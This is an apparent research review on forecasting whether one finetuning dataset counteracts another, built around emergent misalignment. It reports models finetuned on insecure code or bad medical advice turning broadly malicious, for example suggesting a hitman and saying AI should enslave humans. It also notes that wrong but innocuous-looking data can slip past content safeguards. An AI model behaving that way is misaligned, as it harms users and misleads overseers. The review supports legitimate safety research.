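# Predicting whether one finetuning dataset will counteract another from representation geometry

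## Finetuning mixtures and the geometry of their representations

Finetuning is the further training of a language model on a comparatively small set of examples, after the long pretraining that gave the model its general abilities. Developers finetune models to follow instructions, to keep to a house style in code, or to answer questions in one trade. The training set is often a mixture of two or more datasets combined in stated proportions. One dataset may weaken, cancel or strengthen what another teaches, and usually nobody knows which until the model has been trained and tested. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to forecast the interaction from the model's representations, the vectors it computes internally as it processes a text. Whether two datasets produce vectors that lie close together or point in opposite directions may help predict how the datasets will interact in training.

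Two datasets serve as a running example. Dataset A contains several thousand ordinary health questions, each with a confident and harmful answer. Dataset B is ordinary helpful chat about recipes, travel, homework and similar topics. Training on A alone teaches a model to give bad medical advice, but it can also make the model malicious on subjects unrelated to medicine. Adding any text makes A a smaller share of the training, so B counteracts A only if it reduces this wider harm more than the same amount of neutral text would.

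### What finetuning does to the weights

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. In supervised finetuning each example pairs a prompt $x$ with a wanted response $y$, and training lowers a quantity called the loss, which is large when the model gives the wanted response little probability:

$$L = -\sum_{t} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

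A token that the model gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to this sum, and a token with probability 0.9 adds 0.11. Usually the sum includes only the response tokens. For example, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, left the prompts out of the loss when they finetuned eight open-weight models on thirteen datasets. The prompts still matter because the model learns to produce the responses in the context of those prompts.

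The weights are the adjustable numbers inside the model, often billions of them. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one per weight: how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. A training step moves every weight a short way against its slope. Suppose a model had just two weights, at (1.0, 2.0), and the gradient on dataset A were (4, −2). With a step size, or learning rate, of 0.1, the weights would move to (0.6, 2.2). Now suppose the gradient on dataset B, from the same starting point, were (−4, −2). The loss on a mixture is an average over its examples, so for a half-and-half mixture the gradient is the average of the two, (0, −2), and the step ends at (1.0, 2.2). On the first weight B has cancelled A completely. On the second the two agree. (Real training takes anywhere from dozens to thousands of steps, and both gradients change as the weights move, so this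 tidy sum holds exactly for one step and only roughly after that.)

Subtracting the starting weights from the finetuned weights gives a task vector, $\tau = \theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}$. In the two-weight model, after one step on A, it is (−0.4, 0.2). *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) showed that adding the task vectors of several tasks to the starting weights can produce one model that does them all. This differs from training on a mixture, where each step on A starts from weights that B has already moved. A task vector can be computed only after finetuning, which limits its use in a forecast.

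Most experiments on harmful finetuning leave the bulk of the weights alone and use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*. Each original weight matrix $W_0$ stays frozen, and training adjusts only a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + PQ$$

If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 32, $P$ is 4,096 by 32 and $Q$ is 32 by 4,096, so together they hold 262,144 numbers, or about 1.6% of the original. One of the two starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins. *LoRA Without Regret*, Hugging Face's guide to research from Thinking Machines Lab, reports that LoRA matches full finetuning when the settings are right, while using about 67% of the compute.

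The outcome can nevertheless depend on the adapter, which a forecast made from the two datasets alone would not account for. Domingues and colleagues found that none of their thirteen harmful datasets had much effect on one model, Qwen3.8-27B. They suspect this is because of its architecture. Only 16 of its 64 layers use full attention, the usual mechanism for moving information between tokens, and LoRA did not modify the corresponding components in the other 48.

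### Representations and the distances between them

Inside the model, each token of a text has a vector called its hidden state, typically thousands of numbers long. The model is a stack of layers, each of which computes an output from the vector and adds it back in. If the vector is (1, 0) and a layer's output is (0.5, 2), the next layer receives (1.5, 2). This running sum is the residual stream, an idea that goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). The representation of a text therefore depends on the layer and token it is taken from. Two common choices are the vector at the last token of the prompt, where the model has processed the whole question and is about to answer, and the average of the vectors over all the tokens of the response.

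A text embedding is also a vector, but there is only one for the whole text, and it generally comes from a separate model trained to place texts of similar meaning near each other. Embeddings take little compute, and they are available even when the model to be finetuned can only be reached through a company's interface that doesn't expose its hidden states. But a text's embedding doesn't depend on which model is being finetuned, even though the same dataset can change one model a great deal and have no effect on another.

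The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the dot product is 12 + 12 = 24 and each vector has length 5, so the cosine similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. The similarity is 0 for (3, 4) and (−4, 3), which are at right angles, and −1 for (3, 4) and (−3, −4). Length doesn't affect the similarity, so (30, 40) has the same similarity to any other vector as (3, 4) does.

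One way to compare whole datasets, rather than single texts, is to compare their centroids. A dataset's centroid is the mean of its examples' representations. If A has examples at (2, 0) and (4, 2), and B has examples at (0, 2) and (2, 4), their centroids are (3, 1) and (1, 3), and the cosine between the centroids is 0.6. Averaging discards how the examples are distributed around the mean. A dataset with both its examples at (3, 1) has the same centroid as A, and so does a dataset of two unrelated clusters whose overall mean is (3, 1).

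### Emergent misalignment

The wider harm in the running example has a name, emergent misalignment: broad harmful behaviour that appears after finetuning on a narrow harmful dataset. The original case involved code. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, the *Nature* account of a result they first released in February 2025, finetuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with a response that contained a security hole and no word of warning. On new coding tasks the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, which was what the training aimed at. But its answers to questions with no connection to code had changed too. It suggested hiring a hitman to a user who was tired of a husband, and it declared that AI should enslave humans. On a set of eight selected questions about 20% of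 its answers were misaligned, against none from the original GPT-4o, and for the later GPT-4.1 the figure was about 50%. (A second copy of GPT-4o did the scoring, from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values. Scores under 30 counted as misaligned, and incoherent answers did not count at all.)

Control runs narrowed down the cause. Finetuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did finetuning the model to comply with harmful requests. Finetuning on the insecure code also did not have it when the prompts made clear that the user wanted such code, for example for teaching. That last control used the same responses as the harmful run and changed only the prompts, so Betley and colleagues concluded that the apparent intent behind the responses matters, beyond their content. However, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that GPT-4.1 trained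 on the educational version does give misaligned answers when the test prompts resemble the training prompts, which makes the control weaker evidence than it first seemed.

The strength of the effect varies a good deal between studies and between models. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original eight questions were selected afterwards for interesting behaviour, and that the rate was 20% on those questions but 6% on 48 pre-registered ones. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of twelve open models showed it consistently across training seeds, both with more than 200 billion parameters. They found that larger models were more susceptible. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation to size. On their scale, where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst attainable rate of bad behaviour, Ministral-3-14B scored 0.57, Llama-3.3-70B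 0.31 and Qwen3.8-27B 0.001. Ministral also lost almost seven percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its score may come from general damage to the model. Even so, the scores vary too widely to describe the effect of dataset A without naming the model.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) used GPT-4o to generate 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including health, with a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each. Training on wrong answers in any field made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, more so than training on insecure code did, and subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. In mixtures of correct and incorrect data totaling 6,000 examples, some misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health answers were wrong, while code required three quarters.

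In those mixtures the benign part was correct advice, or secure code, from the same field as the harmful part. Dubiński and colleagues instead mixed insecure code with helpful chat, which is closer to dataset B in the running example. On the standard questions, GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of the training set was insecure code. That looks like stronger protection than secure code gave in the OpenAI experiments, though the graders and training settings differed. But when they added an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembles the training data, the rate rose to 22% for a model trained on only 20% insecure code. Whether B "stopped" A therefore depends on which test is used.

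Response length can also confound the comparison. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a handful of benign examples seemed to undo misalignment almost immediately, largely because the responses differed in length. The quick recovery disappeared when the lengths were matched. B can differ from A in many ways besides being benign, and a representation will also encode length and format.

### A result that experts did not foresee

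Nobody seems to have predicted emergent misalignment. The supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* reports no known earlier prediction of such behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence, reporting that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict the result. Pre-registration matters here because surprising results often seem obvious in hindsight. Wang and colleagues suggest that the experts failed because people describe the training task ("insecure code") and its effect ("generally evil") with different concepts. A measurement on the model might predict such effects better than reading the dataset does.

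Some evidence suggests that a model's hidden states before finetuning at least partly predict how it will behave afterwards. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) computed the centroid of models' hidden states at the last token of each training prompt, before any harmful finetuning. They measured the distance of 822 test prompts from this centroid as one minus the cosine similarity. After finetuning, prompts closer to the centroid tended to draw more malicious answers. The rank correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and dataset, where −1 is a perfect inverse ordering and 0 is no relation. It was −0.07 for the same models without harmful finetuning. Li and colleagues averaged the scores over bins of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer for each model. Both choices tend to raise a correlation, but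 the pattern held across many layers. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that hidden states on the test prompts before finetuning could predict alignment scores afterwards.

This distance forecasts where harm will appear if finetuning causes any, but it can't predict whether finetuning will cause harm. The centroid is computed from the hidden state at the last prompt token, which comes before the answer, so it is identical whether the same medical questions are paired with correct or incorrect answers. Domingues and colleagues trained matched controls for twelve of their thirteen datasets, using the same prompts with good responses, and the controls showed almost no misalignment. The distance also failed to predict the effect of small changes in wording. When Li and colleagues paraphrased a question or appended a few random tokens, the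 malice of the answers changed a lot, and its correlation with distance fell to between −0.23 and +0.07.

Companies that sell finetuning as a service and teams that assemble post-training data both need a way to predict how datasets will interact. The companies receive datasets from strangers, and Wang and colleagues warn that wrong but innocuous-looking data could get past safeguards that search for malicious content. The teams face the mixture problem every day, since any harmful examples that slip in will sit among many more benign ones. Thirteen datasets make 78 pairs, so testing every pair at five proportions with three seeds would take 1,170 training runs for a single model. Computing thirteen centroids takes one pass over each dataset and no training.

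Four families of methods could predict whether one finetuning dataset will counteract another. Transferability scores estimate how well a source model or dataset will serve a target task, using little compute and no finetuning. Domain divergences measure how far apart two data distributions are. Some come with theorems that use this distance to bound error, but a distance has no sign, so it cannot by itself distinguish help from harm. Gradient methods compare the weight updates that two datasets would produce from the same starting point. This comparison does have a sign, as in the two-weight model above, where A and B pulled the first weight in opposite directions. The last family uses trait directions, which are directions in the space of hidden states along which a trait such as malice or sycophancy increases.

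## Fixing what counts as counteraction and how to measure it

Each of these methods forecasts a number, so someone has to choose the number first. Whether ordinary chat counteracts harmful medical advice depends on which training runs are compared and what counts as harm in the answers. Let $y$ be the measured rate of A's effect, for example the share of a model's answers to unrelated questions that a judge scores as misaligned. Counteraction is then

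$$C(B \to A) = y(A + \text{filler}) - y(A + B)$$

The filler control is a run that trains on A plus filler, which is neutral data in the same amount as B. Without this run, we would attribute dilution to B. Dilution is the weakening of A's effect that comes only from A being a smaller share of training. The numbers below are invented.

| Training data | Misaligned answers (invented) |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2% |
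| A alone | 30% |
| A + filler | 18% |
| A + B | 4% |

Adding B lowers the rate by 26 points, but adding filler lowers it by 12, so 12 points are dilution and 14 are counteraction. If A + B had come out at 18%, counteraction would be zero even though the model had improved. At 25% it would be −7, meaning B had strengthened A's effect compared with filler. Counteraction can also be expressed as a share of A's effect with filler. That effect is 16 points above the base model's rate, and B removes 14 of them, or 87.5%. The share is easier to compare across datasets whose effects differ in size, but it becomes unstable when the rate with filler is already close to the base model's.

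Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, made a real comparison of much the same shape. Epifano finetuned Qwen2.5-14B on equal parts bad medical advice and ordinary chat, after which 28.5% of its answers to 56 questions were misaligned. The same model then had 107 more training steps, either on correct answers to some of the medical questions or on ordinary chat with answers of similar length. The rate fell to 14.9% with the chat and 2.4% with the corrections. So 13.6 of the 26.1 points came from further training on chat, and the other 12.5 from what the corrections contained. (The 13.6 points aren't strictly dilution, since the model had already learned from the harmful examples.)

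Ordinary chat was the filler in that experiment, but it is dataset B in the running example. Counteraction is relative to the filler, and supposedly neutral data can have effects of its own. Epifano also replaced a quarter of the harmful examples with answers to questions about bicycles, home repair and other unrelated subjects. The rate was 26.3% with the original human answers, about the same as with the deletion alone (26.8%), but 21.8% with a language model's rewrites of those answers. Any dataset B would therefore score 4.5 points higher on counteraction if the filler were the human answers rather than the rewrites, although one of Epifano's three judges did not clearly confirm the difference.

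Benign code can be a poor filler too. Domingues and colleagues found that finetuning on secure code moved Ministral-3-14B by 0.275 on their scale from 0 to 1, while none of their other benign controls exceeded 0.090. The filler's variety matters too. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) trained on a mixture of four harmful domains and used a mixture of four benign ones, with the same number of tokens and steps, as a control. The benign mixture also moved the measure of misalignment, but a large difference remained after Nadaf subtracted its effect. For the running example, it would make sense to run two quite different fillers, neither of them helpful chat, and report the counteraction against each.

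### Direction and trait

$C(B \to A)$ measures how much B counteracts what A teaches. The reverse, $C(A \to B)$, is a different quantity that needs its own measure of what B teaches and its own filler run. Chat data might remove most of the malice that the medical data causes, while the medical data leaves the model's help with recipes unchanged or even improves it. Transfer between skills can also be one-way. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it can't by itself predict both values when they differ.

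The result also depends on which trait is measured. Suppose dataset A also teaches the model to give short, direct answers, which its developer wants, and that 70% of answers are direct after training on A with filler and 40% after training on A with B. The same formula gives 30 points of counteraction, but this is interference because B weakens an effect the developer wanted. On malice, the same pair of datasets shows 14 points of protection.

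Real experiments show a similar dependence. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it for 35 more steps on either secure code or correct health advice. Both datasets reduced misalignment to 0.5% or less. But at the end of the full retraining, the model trained on secure code was less likely to write insecure code than the one trained on health advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that data from another field mainly suppresses the broad harm, while data from the same field does more to reverse the original training. Epifano found a similar pattern after adding carefully written answers on unrelated subjects to the harmful medical mixture. Misalignment fell by 5.8 points, but the model's medical answers hardly improved.

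A single misalignment rate can hide such differences. Domingues and colleagues measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination, in 104 finetuned models. Among pairs of models with identical rates on the eight standard questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Averaged over the models, finetuning on insecure code gave a rate of 0.00 on the standard questions but a shift of 0.18 in discrimination. If insecure code were dataset A, the standard rate alone would suggest that it had no effect for dataset B to counteract.

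Percentage points are also hard to compare between traits that start at different rates. Before finetuning, the models already behaved deceptively on 40% to 70% of the relevant tests, depending on the model, and almost never expressed anti-human views. Domingues and colleagues therefore divided each rise by the room that was left for one:

$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$$

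A rise from 70% to 82% and a rise from 2% to 14% are both 12 points, but the first closes 0.40 of the remaining gap to 100% and the second closes 0.12. A forecast can use either scale, as long as the filler run and the run with B are measured on the same one.

### Budget, ratio and order

Suppose A has 6,000 examples. We can make a half-and-half mixture by replacing 3,000 of them with examples from B, which keeps the total fixed, or by adding 6,000 examples from B, which doubles the amount of training. A is half of the mixture either way, but in the second case the model trains on twice as many of A's harmful examples.

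The gradients show why this matters. Take the two-weight model again, where the gradient on A was (4, −2), and suppose that the filler's gradient is zero. Each step on a half-and-half mixture then follows the average, (2, −1), and moves the weights half as far as a step on A alone. With a fixed total, training covers about half the distance. With twice as many steps it covers about the whole distance, so there is no dilution at all. (This is for plain gradient steps. AdamW, the optimiser that Domingues and colleagues used, rescales each weight's gradient by its recent size, which undoes some of the halving.)

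Wang and colleagues kept the total at 6,000 examples in their mixtures. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, instead added benign data to the harmful set, in amounts from 1% to 50%, which increased the amount of training in proportion. Epifano fixed the number of training steps. Deleting half of the harmful examples cut their share of the mixture from a half to a third, but the remaining examples were repeated more often, so the model still trained on about two thirds as many harmful examples as before. The rate fell only from 28.5% to 26.3%. Replacing the same half with corrected answers lowered it to 14.1%.

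Misalignment doesn't vary simply with the share of harmful data. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes a test that mixed ordinary pretraining text with synthetic documents meant to change how a model associates cheating on tasks with being misaligned. Misalignment rose slightly as the share of ordinary text increased from 50% to 90% to 99%, with the total amount of training kept similar. Misalignment also depends on which harmful examples remain. According to *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), one selected 5% of the harmful data led to a misalignment rate of up to 60%, and another 5% to only 20%. When the test prompts contained cues from the training data, Dubiński and colleagues found individual questions on which misalignment fell as the share of harmful data rose. A filler control therefore has to contain the same examples from A as the run with B, and each mixing ratio needs its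 own control.

Adding chat data can have very different effects even in similar experiments. When Dubiński and colleagues mixed helpful chat with insecure code, misalignment on the standard questions almost disappeared. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that adding unrelated chat to bad financial, medical or sports advice reduced misalignment slightly at best. The type of advice affected misalignment much more than the presence of chat did. The two studies used different models and harmful datasets, so a forecaster can't simply use one result in place of the other.

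The datasets can also come one after the other, in which case the later one may overwrite the earlier one. In *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026), a model that first learned to reason in English and then adapted to other languages lost some of its English ability and was less accurate than with mixed training. But sequential training isn't always worse. *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models* (2026) compares learning a rule directly with learning an earlier rule first and then revising it, with equal numbers of updates on the final rule but more total training for the revised models. Revision gave higher accuracy in most settings, though for the OLMo models joint learning was better with LoRA and revision was usually better with full finetuning. For a sequential forecast, the filler control is a run on A followed by filler.

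### A recovery that depended on answer length

*An Emergent Mirage* reported a quick recovery that came from sequential training and largely disappeared once the answers had matching lengths. Rao, Gong and colleagues used 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky answer and a safe one. They finetuned Qwen2.5-14B in three phases that alternated between risky and safe answers, with some runs starting on risky answers and others on safe ones. Some runs used a single rank-1 adapter and others a rank-32 adapter throughout the model. Every 25 checkpoints, they sampled 50 answers to each of the eight standard questions.

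Misalignment rose sharply in the risky phase, then fell steeply within 40 safe examples. When the risky answers came back in the third phase, the model trained with the single adapter stayed aligned. The safe answers, which GPT-4o had written, were much longer than the risky ones, and the lasting protection seems to have depended on this difference. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the realigned model could become misaligned again. They saw similar trends with medical advice.

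A filler control with answers as long as the safe ones would have exposed the problem. If long neutral answers had produced the same recovery, the safe content would have contributed no counteraction. The loops alternated only between risky and safe answers, so they can't show how much of the recovery came from length and how much from further training of any kind. Epifano's results suggest that content matters, because the chat and the corrections had answers of similar length, on the same base model, and the corrections still ended 12.5 points lower. Epifano did not test whether that recovery would survive more training, which is the test on which the long safe answers had seemed most impressive.

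The choice of test also matters. Rao and colleagues tried StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, and saw no strong sign of misalignment. Their finetuned model gave harmful answers to harmless questions, which is different from complying with harmful requests. Another problem is that one of the standard questions is how to make a quick buck. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) points out that a model trained on risky financial advice should be expected to answer this question badly, and describes a filter that excludes answers from the training domain. Some of the misalignment that rose and fell in the financial loops may therefore have been ordinary bad financial advice.

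### Faults of judges and test questions

Most of these rates depend on a language model as judge. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored identical answers to see how much the scoring alone could change the rate. For a model trained on legal data, the misalignment rate was 26.9% if only scores below 30 counted as misaligned and 42.0% if a score of exactly 30 counted too. Using the probability-weighted average of the judge's possible scores gave 32.7% under both rules. Switching judges from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini raised the rate for another model from 3.7% to 8.0%.

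Cutoffs vary between studies. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, counted alignment scores below 50 as misaligned, while most others use 30. The direction of an effect seems to depend less on the cutoff than its size does. Across 75 runs in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), raising the cutoff from 20 to 40 increased the average reduction in misalignment from 1.6 to 6.7 points, but misalignment fell in at least 96% of the runs at every cutoff. A forecast of whether B will counteract A is therefore easier to check across studies than a forecast of how much it will.

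The standard judging method also finds misalignment after finetuning on harmless data. Gupta and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on unpopular aesthetic preferences and, separately, on correct answers with scatological themes. The judge scored 5.9% and 4.5% of the coherent answers as misaligned, close to the 4.0% that Kaczér and colleagues found after training on insecure code. Gupta and colleagues don't claim that all of these scores are mistakes, since unusual data might weaken a model's safety training. But a judge can easily score a change of style as a change of values. A model finetuned on fiction may answer a question about scuba diving in the voice of a reckless narrator, and one finetuned on database queries may answer a distressed user with a query. The usual prompt may make such errors more likely, because it includes the sentence "I am worried it might be harmful for humans" before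 the request for a score.

False positives cancel in the formula for counteraction only if they are equally common in the filler run and the run with B. If the filler is fiction and B is plain chat, the fiction can inflate $y(A + \text{filler})$ and make B look protective. Reading a sample of the answers flagged as misaligned in both runs would reveal this problem.

Agreement between judges is only weak evidence that their scores are right. Domingues and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Their two judges reached 0.80 with each other but only about 0.6 with a human annotator. On deception, the judges' agreement with the annotator fell to 0.44 and 0.36. The human comparisons are rough because they rely on one annotator and about 22 answers per behaviour. Multiple-choice tests don't need a judge, but they may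 miss the effect. Epifano's models scored within one point of the base model on pooled medical and general exams, even though the judged quality of their medical answers varied by more than 50 points.

Leaving out incoherent answers can also lower the measured misalignment rate without making any answer better. Suppose 20 of 100 coherent answers are misaligned. If B makes 15 of those 20 incoherent and changes nothing else, the rate drops from 20% to 5 out of 85, or 5.9%. This could matter in practice, because Kaczér and colleagues found that mixing in benign data written by other models tended to produce more incoherent answers. Epifano also computed the rate over all attempted answers, and it differed from the usual rate by at most 2.4 points, so incoherence can't explain Epifano's main result.

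When a question set is small, a single question can also distort the result. Gupta and colleagues note that many studies use about 50 questions and some fewer than ten, and Zhang and colleagues describe misalignment as uneven across questions. In one set of 71 answers from Epifano's experiments that two judges both scored as misaligned, 67 answered a single question about gender roles. If a model always fails one of eight questions and never fails the others, its misalignment rate is 12.5%. A dataset B that fixed only that question would show almost as much counteraction as in the invented example at the start.

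More samples per question reduce random error but don't solve this. With 50 answers to each of eight questions, rates of 18% and 4% give a counteraction of 14 points, with a 95% interval of about 4 points either way if the answers are independent. Answers to the same question aren't independent, so the real interval is wider. The interval also leaves out differences between training runs. Epifano ran each condition with three seeds, which set the adapter's starting values and the order of the data, and compared runs with the same seed. Even so, the effect of deleting a quarter of the harmful examples was a fall of 1.7 points, with an interval from a fall of 5.4 points to a rise of 2.0. Domingues and colleagues had only one seed for each combination of model and dataset, so their intervals account for the choice of test questions but not for variation between training runs.

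## Scoring a pair of datasets with transferability estimates

Measuring counteraction takes at least two training runs for each pair of datasets, so a predictor is useful only if it needs much less compute. Transferability scores are among the candidates that need the least. Researchers in computer vision developed most of them for the narrower problem of picking the best of many pretrained models for one labelled dataset without finetuning them all. Each pretrained model, or the dataset it was trained on, is a source, and the labelled dataset is the target. Computing a typical score involves running the target's examples through a source model once and measuring how well the outputs line up with the target's labels. To forecast whether B counteracts A, the natural choice is to treat B as the source and A as the target.

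### Scores based on labels

Negative conditional entropy, or NCE, requires only two lists of labels. Tran, Nguyen and Hassner (2019), in *Transferability and Hardness of Supervised Classification Tasks*, considered pairs of tasks that label the same inputs, such as face photographs labelled once by identity and once by a facial attribute. With $z$ for the source label and $y$ for the target label, the score is

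$$\text{NCE} = -H(Y \mid Z) = \sum_{y,z} \hat P(y,z) \log \hat P(y \mid z)$$

where $\hat P(y,z)$ is the share of inputs that carry both labels. NCE is 0 if the source label always determines the target label, and negative otherwise. Tran and colleagues proved that it limits how badly transfer can go. Take a model trained to the optimum on the source task, freeze everything except its final classifier, and retrain that classifier on the target. Its average log-likelihood on the target's training data will then be at least its log-likelihood on the source task plus the NCE.

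The log expected empirical prediction, or LEEP, drops the requirement that both tasks share their inputs. Nguyen, Hassner and colleagues (2020), in *LEEP*, compute it in three steps. First, the source classifier assigns each of the $n$ target inputs a probability $q_i(z)$ for every source label $z$, even if those labels make no sense for the input. The second step estimates how source labels map to target labels:

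$$\hat P(y \mid z) = \frac{\sum_{i:\, y_i = y} q_i(z)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i(z)}$$

The third step uses this mapping to predict the target labels and averages the log probabilities of the true ones:

$$\text{LEEP} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sum_z q_i(z)\, \hat P(y_i \mid z)$$

Suppose the source model classifies film reviews as positive or negative, and the target is four customer emails.

| Email | True label | Source: positive | Source: negative | Predicted probability of true label |
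|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | complaint | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.74 |
| 2 | complaint | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.62 |
| 3 | thanks | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.68 |
| 4 | thanks | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.68 |

The "positive" column sums to 2.0, and the complaints contribute 0.4 of that, so $\hat P(\text{complaint} \mid \text{positive})$ is 0.2. The "negative" column also sums to 2.0, and the complaints contribute 1.6, so $\hat P(\text{complaint} \mid \text{negative})$ is 0.8. For the first email, the predicted probability of "complaint" is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.74. The other three work the same way, and the average log of the four probabilities is −0.39. A source that gave every email the same probabilities would score log 0.5, or −0.69.

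If we swap the target labels, so that the two angry emails are marked "thanks" and the two grateful ones "complaint", LEEP is still −0.39, because the second step estimates the reversed mapping just as easily. This makes sense for choosing a pretrained model, since a model that separates the two kinds of email is useful whatever we call them. But it is a serious problem for predicting counteraction, because a source that teaches the opposite of the target gets the same score as one that teaches the same thing. NCE and the next two scores also have this property.

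### Scores based on features

The H-score works with the source model's representations, usually called features in this literature, so it doesn't need a source classifier. For features $f(x)$ and target labels $y$, *PACTran* (2022) gives it as

$$H = \operatorname{tr}\!\left(\operatorname{cov}(f(x))^{-1}\, \operatorname{cov}(\mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid y])\right)$$

With a single feature, $H$ is the variance of the class averages divided by the total variance. If one class has feature values 1 and 3 and the other has 7 and 9, the class averages are 2 and 8, their variance is 9, the total variance is 10, and $H$ is 0.9. If the classes were {1, 7} and {3, 9} instead, $H$ would be 0.1. With many features, the inverse of the covariance also discounts redundant features. *PACTran* objects that the H-score is optimal for a least-squares loss, which people rarely use to train classifiers.

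LogME, which You and colleagues introduced in 2021, asks how well a linear model could predict the labels from the features. The best-fitting linear model would overfit, so LogME averages over all possible weights. Let $F$ be the matrix of features, with one row per example, and let $y$ be a column that is 1 for members of one class and 0 for everything else. If the weights have a Gaussian prior with precision $\alpha$ and the noise has precision $\beta$, the average has a closed form:

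$$p(y \mid F) = \int p(y \mid F, w)\, p(w)\, dw = \mathcal{N}\!\left(y;\; 0,\; \tfrac{1}{\beta} I + \tfrac{1}{\alpha} F F^\top\right)$$

LogME is the log of this quantity at the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that maximize it, divided by the number of examples and averaged over the classes. Features that predict the labels only with finely tuned weights score poorly. *Understanding the Transferability of Representations via Task-Relatedness* (2023) points out that a LogME of 1 on an image task doesn't indicate whether transfer will be good or bad until we compare it with other models' scores on the same task.

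### Distances between whole datasets

Two other measures compare the datasets directly. Task2Vec, from Achille and colleagues (2019), turns each dataset into a vector. It adapts a reference network to the dataset and then measures how sensitive the network's predictions are to each of its weights:

$$F_j = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_j}\right)^{2}\right]$$

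This is the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, with inputs $x$ from the dataset and labels $y$ drawn from the network's own predictions. The distance between datasets $A$ and $B$ is one minus the cosine similarity of $F_A/(F_A+F_B)$ and $F_B/(F_A+F_B)$, dividing entry by entry. A correction for the complexity of the source task makes the distance asymmetric. Nguyen and colleagues argue that any good transferability measure should be asymmetric, because transferring from a hard task to an easy one differs from the reverse.

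However, squaring the slopes removes their signs. In the two-weight model from the first section, the gradient was (4, −2) on A and (−4, −2) on B. If every example had its dataset's gradient, the vector of squared slopes would be (16, 4) for both datasets. The distance between the two vectors would be zero, even though the datasets push the first weight in opposite directions.

The optimal transport dataset distance, or OTDD, which Alvarez-Melis and Fusi proposed in 2020, is the lowest average cost of turning one dataset into the other. If A has points at 0 and 2 and B has points at 1 and 5, the cheapest plan moves 0 to 1 and 2 to 5. With squared distances the costs are 1 and 9, so the average is 5, while the alternative plan averages 13. To include the labels, OTDD represents each label by the distribution of inputs that carry it, and adds the distance between those distributions:

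$$\text{OTDD}(A,B) = \min_{\pi} \sum_{i,j} \pi_{ij} \left[ d(x_i, x_j')^2 + W_2(P_{y_i}, P_{y_j'})^2 \right]$$

Here $\pi_{ij}$ is the share of the data that moves from example $i$ of A to example $j$ of B, and $W_2$ is itself an optimal transport distance. *Which Model to Transfer?* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual expectation that a source works better when its gap to the target is small. OTDD is symmetric and never negative, so, as with the divergences that come with error bounds, its sign can't show whether one dataset will counteract the other.

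### How well the scores predict finetuning

LEEP's high correlation with accuracy in early tests seems to come largely from differences in the number of classes per task. Nguyen and colleagues drew 200 target tasks from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and found that LEEP's correlation with accuracy after transfer was above 0.94 for both of their source models. But the tasks had from 2 to 100 classes, and a task with more classes is harder whatever the source. In *How stable are Transferability Metrics evaluations?*, Agostinelli, Pándy and colleagues (2022) ran a similar test on four image collections and included a dummy score that only counted the classes. The dummy score's average rank correlation with accuracy was 0.87, against 0.88 for LEEP. When every task had the same number of classes, LEEP's correlation fell to 0.42, while LogME's rose from −0.78 to 0.46.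 Nguyen and colleagues also found lower correlations on small CIFAR-100 tasks with five classes each, where LEEP's correlation with accuracy after full finetuning was 0.40 for one source model and 0.76 for the other.

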